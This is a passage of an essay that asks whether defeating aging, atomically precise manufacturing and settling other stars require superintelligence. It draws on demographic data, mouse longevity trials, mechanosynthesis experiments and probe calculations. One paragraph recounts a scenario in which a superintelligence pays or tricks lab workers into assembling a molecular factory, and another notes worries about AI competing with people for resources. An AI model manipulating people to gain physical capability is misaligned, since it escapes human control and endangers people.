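Some people would prefer that humanity never hand its future to a separate kind of mind. They think people could keep becoming more intelligent, carefully and gradually, for as long as they liked. Each generation could see how the last change had turned out before deciding on the next, and if a change made people cruel or unhappy, their parents would still be alive to notice.

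After enough rounds of enhancement, humanity's descendants might be far more capable than any AI that could be built this century, and perhaps largely artificial themselves. By Carlsmith's definitions, humanity would then have gained the benefits of superintelligence without building superintelligent AI. Someone who thinks the best futures require minds much greater than ours could also accept this outcome. The two sides would then disagree only about where such minds should come from and how soon they should arrive.

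Biology alone probably can't sustain such growth in capability, because of its limits on speed, size and energy. At some point people would have to move part or all of their thinking into machines, and small errors in preserving their values could build up over many steps. If each generation kept 99 percent of the previous generation's values, only 37 percent would remain after a hundred generations. But human values have changed a great deal over the last hundred generations without enhancement, and few people would want to reverse all of those changes.

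## Can aging be defeated without superintelligence?

If aging were defeated, people would still die in accidents and epidemics, but their risk of dying would no longer rise with age. Human researchers can already slow aging considerably in mice. Whether going further requires superintelligence depends on what is holding the research back.

### How long would people live?

From about age 30, a person's chance of dying in a given year doubles roughly every eight years. Demographers call this pattern the Gompertz law, after the actuary who described it in 1825. If m is the yearly death rate at 30, the rate at age x is

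m × 2^((x − 30)/8)

Halving the death rate at every age therefore gives everyone the risk of someone eight years younger, which adds about eight years of life. A tenfold cut is a little more than three halvings, so it adds about 27 years. Bostrom calculates that people would live about another 1,400 years on average if the death rate instead stayed at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year.

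The table gives the average age at death for people who reach 30 with a yearly death rate of 0.07 percent.

| Change from age 30 onward | Average age at death |
|---|---|
| None | 79 |
| Death rate halved at every age | 87 |
| Death rate cut to a tenth at every age | 106 |
| Death rate doubles every 16 years instead of 8 | 114 |
| Death rate doubles every 32 years | 168 |
| Death rate never rises | about 1,460 |

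If doctors could prevent nine out of ten deaths at every age, the average person would still die at 106, because the remaining risk of death would keep doubling with age. People would live longer on average if the risk instead took twice as long to double, even if doctors cured no diseases.

### Treating one disease at a time

So far, medicine has mostly treated diseases rather than aging, and the gains in life expectancy are shrinking. In the first 19 years of this century, American death rates from heart disease fell by 37 percent and those from cancer by 27 percent, after adjusting for age. Yet life expectancy rose by only 1.9 years, as Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller note in *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (2026). Drug overdoses held the American figure down, but gains have slowed in other rich countries too.

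The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied ten of the world's richer populations in 2024. *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, from his university, the University of Illinois Chicago, reports that life expectancy in the longest-lived populations has risen by an average of only six and a half years since 1990. On current trends, about 5 percent of girls and 2 percent of boys born in the populations studied will live to 100.

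Olshansky's team also calculated how far death rates would have to fall to add one more year to life expectancy. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* gives figures of 9.5 percent for men, starting from a life expectancy of 82, and 20.3 percent for women, starting from 88. Under the Gompertz law, a cut of about 8 percent should be enough in both cases, so the figure for women is surprisingly high.

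José Andrade, Carlo Giovanni Camarda and Héctor Pifarré i Arolas reached a similar conclusion by forecasting how long each generation will live. In the longest-lived countries, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (2025) predicts that these gains will be 37 to 52 percent smaller for people born later. Most of the earlier gains came from preventing deaths among the young, and few such deaths remain to be prevented. Even if death rates improved twice as fast as forecast, life expectancy would rise by only 0.32 years per birth year. The researchers expect no generation born after 1939 to reach 100 on average, according to La Follette School of Public Affairs' *New research reveals longevity gains slowing, life expectancy of 100 unlikely*.

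Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for life-extension research, has a more ambitious standard for progress, which he calls escape velocity. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) argued that medicine could lengthen life more than is commonly thought, even without a complete cure for aging, if treatments improve fast enough to keep people alive until the next improvement. Under the Gompertz law, the death rate at every age would have to halve every eight years. Each person's risk would then stay constant, because medicine would reduce it as fast as aging raised it. Life expectancy would rise by about a year every year, roughly five times the pace since 1990.

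All these forecasts extend trends from a period when hardly anyone was trying to slow aging itself. Olshansky calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and thinks research on the biology of aging could break it. De Grey accepts the data but complains that the title of Olshansky's paper calls radical life extension implausible when the paper gives no reason to think breakthroughs are implausible. The slowdown is good evidence that more of the same medicine won't defeat aging, but it doesn't show that humans can't invent a different kind.

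### Slowing aging in mice

That kind of medicine already exists for mice. In the US government's Interventions Testing Program, three laboratories test each drug on genetically varied mice of both sexes, using enough animals to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent change in lifespan. They publish failures as well as successes.

Austad and colleagues report that the best single drug for extending lifespan in mice is rapamycin, which doctors use to suppress the immune system. It lengthened median lifespan by 23 percent in males and 26 percent in females. Adding acarbose, a diabetes drug, raised the gain in males to 29 percent. Rapamycin works about as well when mice start taking it in late middle age, so a similar drug might help people who are already middle-aged.

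Rapamycin seems to slow aging in general, rather than lengthening these mice's lives just by preventing cancer, which kills about 80 percent of them. When researchers examined mice at 22 months, those on rapamycin had less of nine out of ten kinds of age-related tissue damage. The difference was statistically significant for five of them, including changes in the heart, liver and tendons. Most other drugs have been tested much less thoroughly.

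Biologists are not very good at predicting which drugs will work. *Extension of lifespan by epicatechin, halofuginone and mitoglitazone* (Strong, Nelson et al., 2025) reports that 14 of the first 60 agents the program tested were successful. Of the next six, three lengthened males' lives by 5 to 9 percent, but none helped females. Most of the program's successful drugs work only in males, for reasons nobody fully understands, and five agents have shortened females' lives.

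Nobody has yet proved that any treatment slows aging in people. If a drug did for humans what rapamycin does for mice, somebody who would have died at 80 might live to 100, probably with more healthy years. That would be one of the greatest advances in medicine, but death rates would still rise with age.

### Making old cells young

Partial reprogramming tries to reverse aging rather than slow it. Biologists can turn an adult cell into something like a stem cell by activating four genes. In partial reprogramming, they activate only some of these genes, or activate them only briefly, so that the cell regains some youthful features but stays the same type of cell, such as a neuron or a skin cell.

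In 2020, a team including Harvard biologist David Sinclair's lab activated three of the genes in mice with damaged optic nerves. The nerve cells regrew, and the treatment reversed vision loss in old mice and in mice with glaucoma. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Life Biosciences, a company Sinclair co-founded, had permission from American regulators to test the method in people. The company had treated its first patient by June.

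Scientific American's *World-first* reports that the company plans to treat up to 12 people with glaucoma and later some with another disease of the optic nerve. A virus carries the three genes into cells at the back of the eye, and the genes switch on only while the patient takes an antibiotic. Being able to switch them off matters because reprogramming might turn some cells cancerous. The eye is a relatively safe place to start because a serious mistake there is less likely to kill the patient.

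The trial will reveal little about aging as a whole. Axios' *Longevity medicine's do-or-die moment* (2026) reports that it tests only whether the treatment is safe. Even complete success would rejuvenate only one type of cell in one organ, and the company says it isn't yet attempting to rejuvenate the whole body. But scientists thought of the method, got it working in mice and brought it to patients within about six years, without superintelligence.

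### Drugs designed by AI

The best-known AI-designed drug is rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and mostly affects older people. AI both chose the drug's target protein and designed the molecule that attacks it. *AI Meets IPF*, an account by the drug's developers, describes rentosertib as the first such drug to enter a clinical trial.

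The trial enrolled 71 patients in China, who took either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. BiopharmaTrend reports that patients on the highest single-pill dose, 60 milligrams a day, could breathe out an average of 98.4 milliliters more air than before, while patients on placebo lost 20.3 milliliters. Side effects were about as common on the drug as on placebo. Each group had only about 18 patients, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years. AJMC notes that researchers need longer and larger trials to confirm the result.

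Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received rentosertib in a phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. Two days earlier, the company had announced that the drug might also reverse biological aging. The evidence in *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) comes from six "aging clocks," which estimate a person's biological age from proteins. A drug that relieves a serious lung disease could change many of those proteins without slowing aging elsewhere in the body. The clocks would be much more convincing if someone had shown that people live longer when a drug lowers their estimated biological age.

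Rentosertib is also a favorable example. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that few AI-discovered drugs have reached trials. The ones tested so far tend to do better than other drugs in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but the advantage may not last into later phases. One drug that AI helped identify for the nerve disease ALS failed in an early trial. So narrow AI can produce plausible drugs, perhaps faster, but there is no evidence yet that they work better in patients.

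### A century of biology in ten years?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, expects much more from more capable systems. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as so many copies that it amounts to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." Such a country would probably be a collective superintelligence.

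Amodei argues that these systems could produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that biology has about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or change living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress. He gives several reasons to think that more talent would produce more of them. The same people often make several, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries could also have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. And because most discoveries don't depend on one another, AI systems could pursue many at once.

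Some of these reasons are weaker than they look. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets more money and better students, which makes a second more likely. Amodei also mentions the inventor of mRNA vaccines, whose work other scientists neglected for years. A human already had the idea, and better funding decisions would have been enough to speed up its development.

He also lists limits that intelligence can't simply remove. Cells take days or weeks to grow, and experiments on people can take decades. Biological data are noisy, living things are extremely complicated, trials involve a lot of bureaucracy, and nobody can change the laws of physics. He therefore doubts that AI could produce 100 years of progress in one year, though he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing laboratory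 tests that replace experiments on animals.

Amodei predicts that AI will speed up biology, making advances that human biologists would have made anyway, only later. He hopes that, with luck, the generation now growing up will be able to live as long as they want. If a century of ordinary progress is enough for that, humans could defeat aging by about 2125 without superintelligence. They might take longer, since research productivity has been falling, but the delay would matter mainly to the people who died in the meantime. In Bostrom's simplest model, building superintelligence would benefit people alive today at any risk of extinction below 97 percent.

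### What is holding the research back?

Better ideas would certainly help, since most of the drugs that experts propose for the mouse program fail. But testing ideas is slow too.

Suppose 10,000 people aged 70 join a trial, half take a drug and half a placebo, and about 2 percent of the placebo group die in the first year. If the drug cuts death rates by 10 percent, the researchers need about 2,800 deaths to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, which takes about 11 years. If it immediately halves death rates, 65 deaths are enough, and the trial takes about five months. Amodei also argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A superintelligence that designed much better drugs would therefore speed up the trials as well.

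A drug that only stopped aging would not immediately lower anyone's risk of dying. A 70-year-old who took it would still have a 70-year-old's risk, so death rates in the treated and placebo groups would diverge only as the placebo group got older. Even if the drug stopped aging completely, a trial would take about four years, whether humans or a superintelligence had designed the drug.

Researchers could avoid that wait if they had a quick and reliable measure of how fast somebody is aging. Austad and colleagues describe an attempt to find one with a narrow AI model that learned from the levels of 1,051 substances in the blood of mice. For each of five treatments known to lengthen life, the researchers trained the model on untreated mice and mice given any of the other four, then tested whether it could recognize the one left out. In male mice, it recognized all five.

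The model also predicted longer lives for females on two drugs that don't lengthen females' lives. Austad and colleagues take this as a sign that the drugs cause some of the same changes in both sexes. But for someone screening new drugs, these predictions would be false positives. A superintelligence might find a much better measure, but someone would still have to check at least once that people who scored well on it lived longer.

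One obstacle is a lack of money, which can be solved without any new biology. For nearly a decade, scientists have wanted to test whether metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, delays the diseases of old age. They agreed with American regulators on how to measure success, so regulation isn't what is holding up the trial. It would cost about $50 million, and nobody has paid for it, perhaps because no company can profit much from a drug whose patent has expired. Funders may also have scientific doubts, since a program that tests drugs in mice could not confirm earlier reports that metformin lengthens life.

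Governments could fund several such trials for a tiny fraction of what they spend on health care. They could also pay for much more testing in animals. One project proposes to test a million treatments in a few years for less than $5 million by using worms, which age about 50 times faster than mice. Many of the results wouldn't carry over to people, but dogs could provide a better test. Researchers are already giving rapamycin to pet dogs in a trial large enough to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 9 percent change in lifespan.

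### Is aging too complicated for human minds?

Even with plenty of money and time, humans might fail to defeat aging because they can't understand it well enough. The Gompertz law gives some reason for this worry. Suppose that ten independent kinds of damage each cause a tenth of deaths at every age. Repairing nine of them would add about 27 years to the average life, but repairing all ten would add more than a thousand. A civilization that could repair most kinds of damage but not all would therefore never defeat aging.

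The repairs would also have to work together. Twenty treatments can be combined in more than a million ways, and a treatment that is safe alone might be deadly in combination with others. Austad and colleagues say that a change in one of the body's systems usually affects many others, and that biologists still know relatively little about how aging works. If the solution depends on thousands of interactions at once, perhaps no human could understand it, and dividing the problem among specialists wouldn't help.

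But researchers can sometimes change a system without understanding it. Rapamycin delays damage in many mouse organs, though nobody can fully explain how. A mutation in a single gene can lengthen a mouse's life by more than 40 percent. The different kinds of damage may therefore share a few controls. Some bowhead whales live for more than 200 years, so a large mammal can age much more slowly than people do, and this slower aging evolved without anyone understanding how aging works. These examples don't prove that a few simple changes would stop human aging, since even long-lived mice and whales grow old.

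Where the details do matter, AI short of superintelligence could track far more of them than a person can. The blood test for mice is an early example. Doctors could also replace some worn-out cells and organs instead of working out how to repair them. Some people hope to repair cells with molecular machines, but engineers would first have to learn to build such machines.

De Grey's idea of escape velocity also makes the problem easier, because researchers wouldn't have to find all the repairs at once. If the first few treatments added 30 years, biologists would have 30 years to study whatever killed people next. Some of those causes of death may be unknown today because nobody lives long enough to die of them. A superintelligence might be able to predict them from a sufficiently accurate simulation of the body. Otherwise, it would have to wait until people reached 150 to observe them, just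 as human doctors would.

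## Does atomically precise manufacturing need superhuman designers?

Atomically precise manufacturing means building objects by placing atoms or molecules exactly where a design specifies. Some people hope it will produce machines that repair cells. Eric Drexler, who later proposed comprehensive AI services, popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out much of the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992).

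In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift and react wherever they happen to collide in the right way. Drexler wanted to use machinery to control where they react. A device would hold a reactive molecule, press it against a chosen spot until a bond formed, and pull away, leaving some atoms behind. Repeating this process, called mechanosynthesis, many times would build up a solid object.

*Nanosystems* estimated that one device could perform about a million operations a second. At that rate, it would take 19 billion years to place the 6 × 10^23 atoms in 12 grams of carbon one by one. Drexler's proposal therefore required vast numbers of devices working at once. Early proposals relied on microscopic machines that copied themselves. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit Drexler co-founded, notes that by 2004 he and Chris Phoenix preferred desktop factories. *Nanosystems* calculated that a mature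 system could make a kilogram of product, or double its own capacity, in less than three hours. Doubling that quickly, a one-kilogram factory could grow into a million tons of factories in under four days, given enough energy and raw material.

People often assume atomically precise manufacturing when they predict extremely cheap goods, medical devices that work inside cells, or very light interstellar probes. If it needed superhuman designers, those predictions would depend on superintelligence too.

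### The debate with Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines were impossible. The Foresight Institute quotes him as saying that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers."

Smalley objected that a machine's fingers would be too fat to build things atom by atom. A chemical reaction involves perhaps a dozen nearby atoms, and he thought the machine would have to control each of them separately. Its fingers would be made of atoms too, so they wouldn't all fit into a space about a nanometer (a billionth of a meter) across. He also thought the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off.

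Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter, published by the Foresight Institute, that his machines, like enzymes and ribosomes, would have no such fingers. A ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins, brings the next building block to the end of a growing chain. The bonds inside each molecule keep most of the other atoms in place, and the block leaves its carrier because it forms a new bond with the chain.

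C&EN, a chemistry magazine, published a longer exchange that December. Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but said they need water. He argued that a machine working in water might make what living cells make, but couldn't make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his factories would move molecules mechanically, without liquid. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he wrote in 2004 that no scientist he knew of had been willing to endorse the claim that controlled chemistry needs water.

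*A Matter of Size* (2006), the National Research Council's review of the US government's nanotechnology program, took neither side. The committee thought people could calculate how atomically precise factories might perform, but could not reliably predict their speed, error rates, efficiency, range of possible reactions or the best way to develop them. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

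### Building with a microscope

A scanning tunneling microscope moves a sharp needle just above a surface and measures the tiny current between them. Since about 1990, scientists have also used the needle to move atoms. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026) explains that the main difficulty is the needle's tip, because researchers rarely know its exact shape and touching the surface can change it. The team, based mostly at the University of Nottingham, built a cluster of three copper atoms by depositing atoms from a tip. It could rarely deposit several single atoms in a row, but another group has done so much more consistently.

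CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, inverted the arrangement in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025). It replaced the needle with a silicon chip and scattered tall molecules on the surface below. Each molecule serves as both a probe and a tool for building on the chip. Chemists know the molecules' structure because they synthesized them.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used these tools to place pairs of carbon atoms in four steps:

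1. Remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, leaving two reactive spots.
2. Use a voltage to remove the iodine atom that protects the tool's carbon pair.
3. Turn off the voltage and bring the chip and tool together, 50 trillionths of a meter at a time, until the carbon bonds to the silicon.
4. Pull them apart, so that the tool's own bond to the carbon breaks and the pair stays on the chip.

The method produced the intended result in 327 of 351 attempts, or 93 percent. The largest pattern contained 18 carbon atoms. The team also joined new pairs to ones already in place, making chains of four atoms. They did this in a vacuum, without water or the many "fingers" Smalley said an assembler would need, so his objections fail as general arguments. The work doesn't show whether machines can make steel this way.

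A related paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), used the same tool on bare silicon without prepared spots. The tool left its carbon behind only about 54 percent of the time, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. This was so unreliable that the team could rarely aim for a structure that took more than five steps. The team then replaced a germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

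AI has helped with simpler tasks. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) describes a system trained at Oak Ridge National Laboratory to slide carbon monoxide molecules across copper with a needle. The system learned which voltage, current and speed worked best, but a person had to restore the needle when its tip changed. *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* (Adrien, 2026) describes an Oak Ridge experiment in which an AI spent more than 25 hours moving molecules one by one.

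| Experiment | Largest structure | Reliability | Temperature above absolute zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowie and colleagues: adding carbon pairs | 18 carbon atoms | 93% of 351 attempts | 4°C |
| Blue and colleagues: removing silicon atoms | About 10 atoms removed | All 163 attempts | 4°C and 77°C |
| Narasimha and colleagues: arranging molecules on copper | 37 molecules | Needed human help when the tip changed | About 10°C |

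If each step succeeds 93 percent of the time, a ten-step structure comes out right about half the time, and a hundred-step structure less than once in a thousand tries. A million-atom part would have an even chance of being perfect only if the machine made no more than about one mistake in 1.4 million placements. Even 163 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of about 2 percent.

Correcting mistakes would help a lot. Cells copy DNA with about one error in 100,000 letters, then proofread and repair it, which reduces the errors to about one in a billion. Blue and colleagues took a first step toward this kind of correction by removing a stray silicon atom from a pattern. Speed is further behind. Cowie and colleagues took a new image after each tiny movement toward the tool, so placing one carbon pair could require many images, whereas Drexler's devices would do a million operations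 per second.

### Building with proteins and DNA

Cells already build molecules precisely and in bulk. A bacterial ribosome adds about 20 amino acids a second to a protein, with roughly one mistake in several thousand. In 1981 Drexler proposed that engineers use this machinery to make proteins designed to fold into machine parts, then use the resulting machines to build better ones. He thought designing such proteins might be easier than predicting how natural proteins fold, because designers could choose ones that fold predictably.

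DNA is simpler to design with than proteins because its letters pair according to a fixed rule. In 2006 Paul Rothemund folded strands of about 7,000 letters into shapes roughly 100 nanometers across, using about 200 short strands to staple each one together. Brevix's *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026) mentions a computational method for structures about 1,000 nanometers across. But proteins can do far more kinds of chemistry.

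In protein design, narrow AI has supplied a skill that human designers lack. A chain of 100 amino acids has about 10^130 possible sequences, and no person can tell how one will fold by looking at it. In 2023 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published RFdiffusion, an AI program that generates protein shapes. A second program chooses amino acids that should fold into the shape, and a third predicts whether they will. Biologists then make the most promising proteins and test them. When the laboratory designed proteins to stick to particular targets, about 19 percent worked, roughly a hundred times the success rate of its older method.

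Designing a protein that sticks to a target is much easier than designing one that works as a machine. In 2022 David Baker's laboratory designed proteins that assembled into an axle and a ring around it. The parts seemed able to turn, but nothing drove them in a chosen direction.

These programs also had to learn from protein structures that biologists had measured over half a century and shared in a public database, which now holds about 200,000. Mechanosynthesis has no comparable collection, and CBN treats the data behind its experiments as intellectual property. Narrow AI might be less useful there until researchers do many more experiments and publish the results.

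### What is holding the field back?

In the steps people have taken so far, designs have been ahead of tools. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* notes that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, coauthors of CBN's main papers, had done more than two decades of theoretical work on such reactions. They had to wait for instruments that could carry out the reactions.

Designing a whole factory would be far harder, but it might not require anyone to think about every atom. Engineers already use narrow software to design computer chips with more than 100 billion transistors, mostly by repeating standard parts. A molecular factory could also repeat a few kinds of machine many times. But molecular machines would move, unlike transistors, and the comparison would fail if neighboring machines interfered with each other in ways that were hard to predict.

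Fabrication is a more obvious obstacle. CBN works with one chip at a time, close to absolute zero, and needs a fresh tool molecule for each carbon pair. A factory would have to reload its tools and run enormous numbers of them at once. Alonso Perez and colleagues ask whether AI control of the tip, with error correction, could extend atom-by-atom assembly to objects large enough to see. They think this would require a complete system that could detect what had happened and select the next action.

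Testing is also difficult, because images of molecules can be misleading. The Nottingham group made images with bright lines where it expected weak bonds between molecules. Another team then found similar lines between molecules that sat close together but were not bonded. The lines came largely from the bending of the probe.

More funding and public data might speed up the field considerably, even if its researchers were no cleverer, because so few groups work on it. The Canadian government and a company that prints banknotes fund CBN, and the US Department of Energy has a project to make sharper microscope tips by mechanosynthesis. A member of CBN's team writes in Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) that patent applications replaced journal articles.

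The physics is still partly unknown. No known law forbids an atomically precise desktop factory, but the National Research Council's doubts about the speed and error rate of such a factory would also apply to one that a superintelligence designed.

### Could superintelligence skip the experiments?

In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that worked out how proteins fold and emailed DNA sequences to commercial laboratories. Somebody it had paid or tricked would mix the resulting proteins, which would form a primitive molecular factory that could build better ones. He thought this might take about a week. AlphaFold has since solved much of the folding problem without being superintelligent, but the plan also requires proteins that work together as a programmable machine on almost the first attempt.

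CBN's results show why this is hard. Cowie and colleagues calculated the strengths of the two bonds that compete when the tool pulls away: 5.200 electronvolts for the bond to the tool and 5.139 for the bond to the silicon. The difference of only about 1 percent suggests that the carbon should stay with the tool, but in the experiments it nearly always stayed on the chip.

A more detailed simulation of the whole movement agreed with the experiment, so better modeling could replace some laboratory work. A superintelligence might be very good at such modeling, but it would still have to measure the exact shape of a particular needle or the position of a stray atom on a particular chip.

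Designers can also avoid needing extremely accurate predictions by leaving a safety margin. When Blue and colleagues replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, the bond's calculated strength rose from 5.213 to 5.488 electronvolts. That made the bond much less likely to break by mistake, even if the calculations were slightly wrong. Ordinary engineers do the same when they make a bridge stronger than their calculations require.

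As in other experimental fields, a superintelligence would save time mainly by choosing better experiments and so needing fewer of them. That would make it necessary only for faster progress. It would be strictly necessary if no combination of humans and weaker AI could ever design a working factory, but no experiment so far suggests this.

*Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) still calls the molecular factory a long-term goal. Human researchers have taken only the first steps toward it, so later steps could still be too hard for them.

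### Which goals depend on it?

Drugs, cell reprogramming and replacement organs could all slow or reverse aging without molecular factories. Reviving people from preserved brains is more likely to need them, because doctors would have to repair an enormous amount of damage at a very small scale. Emulating the brain on a computer might avoid the repairs, but would still require scanning it in extraordinary detail.

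Ordinary automation could make goods much cheaper. Factories already make the machines that other factories use. If robots did all the work and industry doubled in size every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in a decade. That is far slower than Drexler's three-hour doubling, but fast enough to transform an economy.

Lasting safety and moral progress don't obviously require atomic precision. A factory that could make almost anything could also make weapons, so a civilization without one might find it easier to stay safe. Space travel would suffer more without atomic precision, because a probe that weighs a million times as much needs a million times the energy to reach the same speed.

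## Can other stars be settled without superintelligence?

The fastest spacecraft now leaving the solar system would take more than 70,000 years to travel as far as the nearest star. The evidence on settling other stars is mostly calculations about machines that don't exist yet. These calculations suggest that AI well short of superintelligence would be enough, provided engineers can build a factory that makes all of its own parts.

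These calculations use a method that Drexler called exploratory engineering. The engineer designs a machine that known physics allows, then asks whether people could plausibly build it someday. A clumsy design is enough, because any machine that would work shows that the task is possible. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, admit that it is much easier to show that physics allows a machine than to estimate when or how anyone could build it. To bridge this gap, they assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and to automate any task that can be performed.

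### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied what it would take to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach, a much harder task than reaching a nearby star.

Each probe would carry a replicator, the part that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds copies of itself. "Eternity in Six Hours" assumes a replicator weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. An acorn is even lighter, at about a gram, and can build an oak tree. The paper's upper limit for a replicator is 500 tons, based on a self-replicating probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980.

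A fixed launcher, such as a long row of electromagnetic coils, would accelerate the probe, so the probe would only need enough fuel to stop. If v is its speed and u is a measure of how fast the rocket's exhaust comes out, both as fractions of the speed of light, then

launch mass ÷ replicator mass = e^(artanh(v)/u)

A fusion rocket's exhaust velocity is about 0.0843 times the speed of light. Stopping from 80 percent of the speed of light therefore requires a launch mass about 456,000 times that of the replicator. A 30-gram replicator needs a probe of nearly 14 tons, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 15.

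| Speed (share of light speed) | Rocket for stopping | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tons | 760 million | 2 |
| 50% | Fission | 35 tons | 120 million | 2 |

The extra probes allow for collisions with dust. The fusion option takes the most energy. Each probe would have about 9 × 10^20 joules of kinetic energy, so 1.52 billion of them would have 1.37 × 10^30. If solar collectors capture a third of the sunlight and the launcher loses half of what it receives, the Sun has to supply six times as much, or about 8 × 10^30 joules, which it gives off in six hours.

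Machines would take Mercury apart and turn it into mirrors that orbit the Sun and collect its light. They would start with one square kilometer of solar panels and use the power from each batch of mirrors to mine material for the next. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that taking apart the whole planet would take 31 years.

### A slow ship to the nearest star

If replicators weighed 500 tons instead of 30 grams, launching them to all those galaxies would take as much energy as the Sun emits in 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg's small replicator might well require atomically precise manufacturing, so a civilization without that technology could be limited to heavy ones. But a heavy replicator could still reach a nearby star if it traveled slowly.

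The table applies the same rocket formula to one 500-ton replicator with a fusion rocket. It compares the launch energy with the world's present energy use, which *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) puts at 20 trillion watts.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Journey to the nearest star | Launch mass | Launch energy, as world energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
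| 1% | 420 years | 560 tons | 3 days |
| 10% | 42 years | 1,640 tons | 2.4 years |
| 50% | 8 years | 338,000 tons | 15,000 years |

A worse engine also matters less at low speed. Halving the exhaust speed would square the ratio of launch mass to replicator mass, raising it from 456,000 to about 200 billion at 80 percent of light speed but only from 1.13 to 1.27 at 1 percent.

Dust is a bigger problem inside a galaxy than between galaxies. In Muehlhauser's interview *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, Sandberg says that dust in galaxies can be a few million times denser, which might limit very fast probes to about a thousand parsecs, or 3,300 light-years. That would still leave a great many stars in range, and a probe moving at less than a tenth of the speed of light could survive collisions with larger grains. A civilization that traveled this slowly could still reach nearby stars, though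 it would lose distant galaxies to the expansion of the universe.

### How intelligent does a probe have to be?

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will have AI and self-replicating machines within the next few thousand years, but not that the AI will be smarter than people. They suggest modified animal brains as an alternative to AI, and they say Freitas's probe needed only "basic AI." They also point out that a spaceship carrying human couples, life support, a large database and a factory would count as a self-replicating probe, because the crew could have children and build another ship.

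However, their assumption about automation is very strong. If people could automate any task, they could automate scientific research and military strategy too, and enough copies of the systems doing that work would probably amount to a collective superintelligence. So the calculation doesn't by itself show that a civilization could settle the stars without superintelligence. Whether it could depends on which tasks the probes would have to do.

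Most of the tasks are industrial: finding ore, refining it, making parts, assembling them and fixing whatever breaks. According to the mathematician Barlow's *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (2012), this would take a lot of skill but not human-level initiative or judgment. A probe would have to work out, for example, what an asteroid contains and whether it can get the material to the factory. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that "lower order intelligence might be adequate," since many animals build elaborate structures and find their way through complicated places without much general intelligence.

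Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, think narrow AI could in principle run most interstellar missions, but not those in which probes build homes for people. Space habitats are complicated and fail in unexpected ways, and a mistake could kill everyone inside. They think building one would require a broad range of abilities "at similar or superior levels to humans," and they expect changing a planet's climate to be harder still. But settlers could live in habitats without changing a planet's climate, and AI at the level of human experts would have the "similar" abilities needed to build them. Engineers could also build and test habitats near Earth for centuries before sending a probe to build one elsewhere.

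Current AI may be better at designing such a probe than at running it. Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University, argues that language models are better suited to the human social world than to the physical one, because they don't learn by sensing and moving. He suggests combining neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. He also worries that a superintelligence able to act in the physical world could compete with people for resources, so he wants a probe's AI to be capable enough for its job and constrained in everything else. Barlow thinks it might be wise to limit the probes' intelligence even if people could make them smarter.

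A more intelligent probe might build its factory faster, but this would speed up settlement only slightly, because most of the time is spent flying. In Barlow's plan, probes fly at 1 percent of light speed, cover up to 100 light-years at a time, and take 1,000 years to build a factory and launch the next generation. A 100-light-year flight takes 10,000 years. If a superintelligence cut the building time to one year, settlement would therefore spread only 10 percent faster. Even increasing the building time to 10,000 years would only roughly halve the speed.

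### Making every part

A self-replicating factory must be able to make everything it needs to build another factory, a property engineers call closure. NASA slides by Ellery add energy closure, which requires the factory to generate more energy than it uses, and information closure, which requires the instructions for building it to fit in its own memory.

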